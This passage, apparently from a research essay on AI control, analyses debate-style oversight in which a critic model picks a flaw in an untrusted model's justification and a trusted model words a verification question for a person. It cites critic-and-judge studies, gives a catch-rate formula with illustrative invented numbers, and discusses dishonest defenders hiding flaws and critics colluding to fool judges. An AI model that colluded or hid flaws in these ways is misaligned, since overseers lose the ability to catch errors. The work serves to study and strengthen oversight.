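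Because overseers can copy an AI model, the trusted model in the mixed arrangement could consult a fresh copy of the defender before writing its question. It would ask what the unclear terms in several steps meant, without revealing which step the critic disputed. In the drug trial, it could ask whether "patients in the final analysis" includes those who died during the run-in. The person would then see the copy's definition beside the question.

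The 2019 group also encountered arguments that were misleading even though every claim in them was correct. According to *Debate update*, they solved this by letting debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. The critic in the mixed arrangement needs to be able to do the same, because the drug-trial justification could mislead even if every figure in it is correct.

### How objections can go wrong

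The defender can claim that a good question has changed the meaning, to get a vaguer one. The critic can object to a fair question to make its wording more damning. Both are stronger than the trusted model that has to decide who is right.

Requiring a concrete case limits the damage, because the trusted model only has to work out the correct answer in that case. The trusted model should also collect both objections before showing either party the other's, so that neither can tailor its objection. If the trusted model can't decide, the overseers could put each version of the question to a different group of people. An untrusted model could then raise confusing objections just to use up people's time, which is another reason to allow each party only one objection.

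### Whether critics help weaker judges

The best recent evidence on critics comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Strong models answered nearly 1,000 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In the baseline, the strong model also defended its answer. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model read the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view.

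The table shows the judges' scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research. The scores are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and defence | With a critic as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
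| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference for the other two. A simpler prompt reduced the first Qwen pairing's gain to 7.3 points. For the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

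In one success, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the program's test for impossible totals was too weak. The judge confirmed that a tree with three nodes needs a total of at least 5, saw that the program would allow a total of 3, and rejected it. The critic had reduced a long program to one claim that a weaker model could check.

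Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. Neither condition held for the two pairings that didn't improve. In one of those pairings, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the code had a special rule for that case, and it dismissed the objection.

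A verification question might have prevented this mistake, though the study didn't try one. A judge can summarise a critic's speech without checking anything, but has to check the program to answer "What does the program print when n is 0?"

The researchers later added competition maths, where the critic improved on the baseline in two of three pairings. For gpt-oss, though, the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 68.2 when it also read the defence, and 74.6 with the critic, so the critic did no more than make up for the harm done by the defence.

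Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference in the pairings that improved, so the mixed arrangement may lose little by allowing the critic only one explanation. But these critics were free to agree with an answer and had not been trained to win, and the judges were AI models from the same families as the critics.

People may benefit less. In an earlier experiment reported in *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, people did about as well without arguments as with arguments and counterarguments for two competing answers. But they were weighing whole arguments, and a short question about one step may be easier.

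### A formula for comparing the arrangements

For a verification question to catch a flaw, somebody has to ask an exposing question, its sense has to survive any rewriting, and the person has to answer it correctly. Let e, s and h be the chances of these three events, each assuming that the ones before it have happened. Then

chance of catching the flaw = e × s × h

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

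| Arrangement | e | s | h | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untrusted model writes the question | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| The trusted model writes the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| The critic chooses and words the question | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| The critic chooses and the trusted model words it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

With these numbers, who chooses the target matters much more than who words the question. The mixed arrangement catches about twice as many flaws as the trusted model alone, but only slightly more than the critic alone.

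Rewriting pays only if it helps the person more than it damages the question. Let h₀ be the person's chance of answering correctly with the critic's wording, and h₁ the chance with the trusted model's wording. Rewriting catches more flaws when

e × s × h₁ > e × h₀

and therefore when

s > h₀ / h₁

The break-even value of s here is 0.6 / 0.85, or about 0.71. It doesn't depend on how good the critic is at finding flaws, because e cancels out. If s were 0.7 instead of 0.8, rewriting would do slightly more harm than good. If objections raised s to 0.9, the mixed arrangement would catch 61% of flaws.

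The 0.6 for the critic's own wording may be too low, because a critic that has found a real flaw has an incentive to help the person see it, unlike a dishonest defender, which words a question to hide the flaw. If the critic's wording gave h₀ = 0.8, the break-even would rise to 0.94, and rewriting with s = 0.8 would lower the chance of catching the flaw from 0.64 to 0.54.

However, a critic that tries to reveal the truth may not succeed. When Kenton, Janzer and their colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. People might also stop believing a critic that calls every step catastrophic. Nobody has measured h₀ or h₁ for human checkers in this arrangement.

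### The cost of rejecting honest work

A critic's slant may help expose real flaws, but it can also make sound work look flawed. That risk may be a stronger reason for rewriting the critic's questions than the number of flaws caught. In the early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem, so the judge presumably rejected many correct solutions.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 justifications are flawed and that the critic's wording is effective, with h₀ = 0.8. Suppose also that people wrongly reject 25% of sound justifications when the critic words the question and 12% when the trusted model does. These percentages are invented too.

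| Wording | Flawed justifications caught | Sound justifications rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's | 64 of 100 | 225 of 900 |
| The trusted model's | 54 of 100 | 108 of 900 |

Rewriting misses about ten more flaws and saves 117 sound justifications. It is worthwhile if missing a flaw costs less than about 12 times as much as rejecting sound work. In general, let p be the share of justifications that are flawed, L the cost of missing a flaw, C the cost of a wrong rejection, and f₀ and f₁ the rates of wrong rejection with the critic's and the trusted model's wording. Rewriting pays when

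p × L × e × (s × h₁ − h₀) + (1 − p) × C × (f₀ − f₁) > 0

Meaning loss also causes wrong rejections, and these add up when a strict procedure asks many questions, so f₁ could exceed f₀.

Allowing the critic to report that it found no flaw would reduce wrong rejections. Permission alone probably isn't enough, because Kenton, Janzer and their colleagues found that reward overrode an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Developers could also penalise the critic for each dispute that the person's answer doesn't support. But a large penalty would make it less likely to raise subtle flaws that people might not recognise, which would lower e.

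### When the critic colludes or misses the flaw

The high value of e depends on the critic wanting to expose the defender. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try their hardest to win, and that misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to start training with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that discourages collusion.

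A colluding critic could dispute a harmless step, such as whether 35 of 175 is 20%. If e fell to 0.05, the mixed arrangement would catch only about 3% of flaws, and better wording wouldn't help. The critic could also name the right step but give a weak reason, and then not object when the trusted model's question missed the point.

As a backup, the trusted model could write its own question before it sees the critic's choice. With the invented numbers, and assuming that the two questions succeed independently, asking both would catch about 66% of flaws if the critic is honest and about 28% if it is colluding. The person would have to answer a second question, though, which adds another chance of wrongly rejecting sound work.

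An honest critic can also miss the flaw, or know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. If e fell to 0.2 for such well-hidden flaws, the mixed arrangement would catch about 14% of them. The backup would probably help less with these flaws, because the trusted model would struggle with them too. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, not by inventing objections, so a critic's failure to object is weak evidence that a justification is sound.

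### An experiment to measure e, s and h

Researchers could also measure all three chances by planting flaws in analyses of old drug trials, as overseers might do to test a trusted model. This would require several hundred analyses with one flaw each, a similar number of sound ones, and experts' notes on what a question must cover to expose each flaw.

An experiment to measure e would have the defender, the trusted model and the critic each write a question about every flawed analysis. The experts would mark the questions whose correct answers reveal the flaw, without knowing who wrote them. The defender should know about the flaw and try to hide it. The critic should be trained to win, unlike the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study.

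An experiment to measure s would have the trusted model rewrite the critic's exposing questions and the experts check whether the rewritten questions still expose the flaw. Running it with and without objections would show whether objections help.

An AI checker could save the experts some work, but it would need testing too. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested three models that judge translations. Rewording the material changed only about 3% of their verdicts, but inverting the polarity of the test cut the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 96.6% to 38.6%. A checker with that weakness might well approve a rewrite that turns a question into its opposite.

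Back-translation offers another way to check the trusted model's question. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), a model that saw only the translation of a debate motion translated it back into English, and a judge looked for changes in meaning. Similarly, a model could read only the trusted model's question and infer what the critic disputed. If its answer leaves out the difference between the two groups, the question probably does too.

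To measure h, human checkers would answer the exposing questions, with either the critic's wording or the trusted model's assigned at random. The same checkers would answer questions about the sound analyses to measure f₀ and f₁.

If the invented numbers were right, about 50 answers for each wording would usually be enough to show that people answer the trusted model's questions better than the critic's when the rewriting hasn't garbled them (85% against 60%). But whether rewriting helps overall depends on the garbled questions too. With those included, the trusted model's wording would succeed 68% of the time against 60% for the critic's, and showing that difference would take about 560 answers for each wording. A small study could therefore show that the trusted model's ungarbled questions are much easier to answer, but not whether rewriting catches more flaws.
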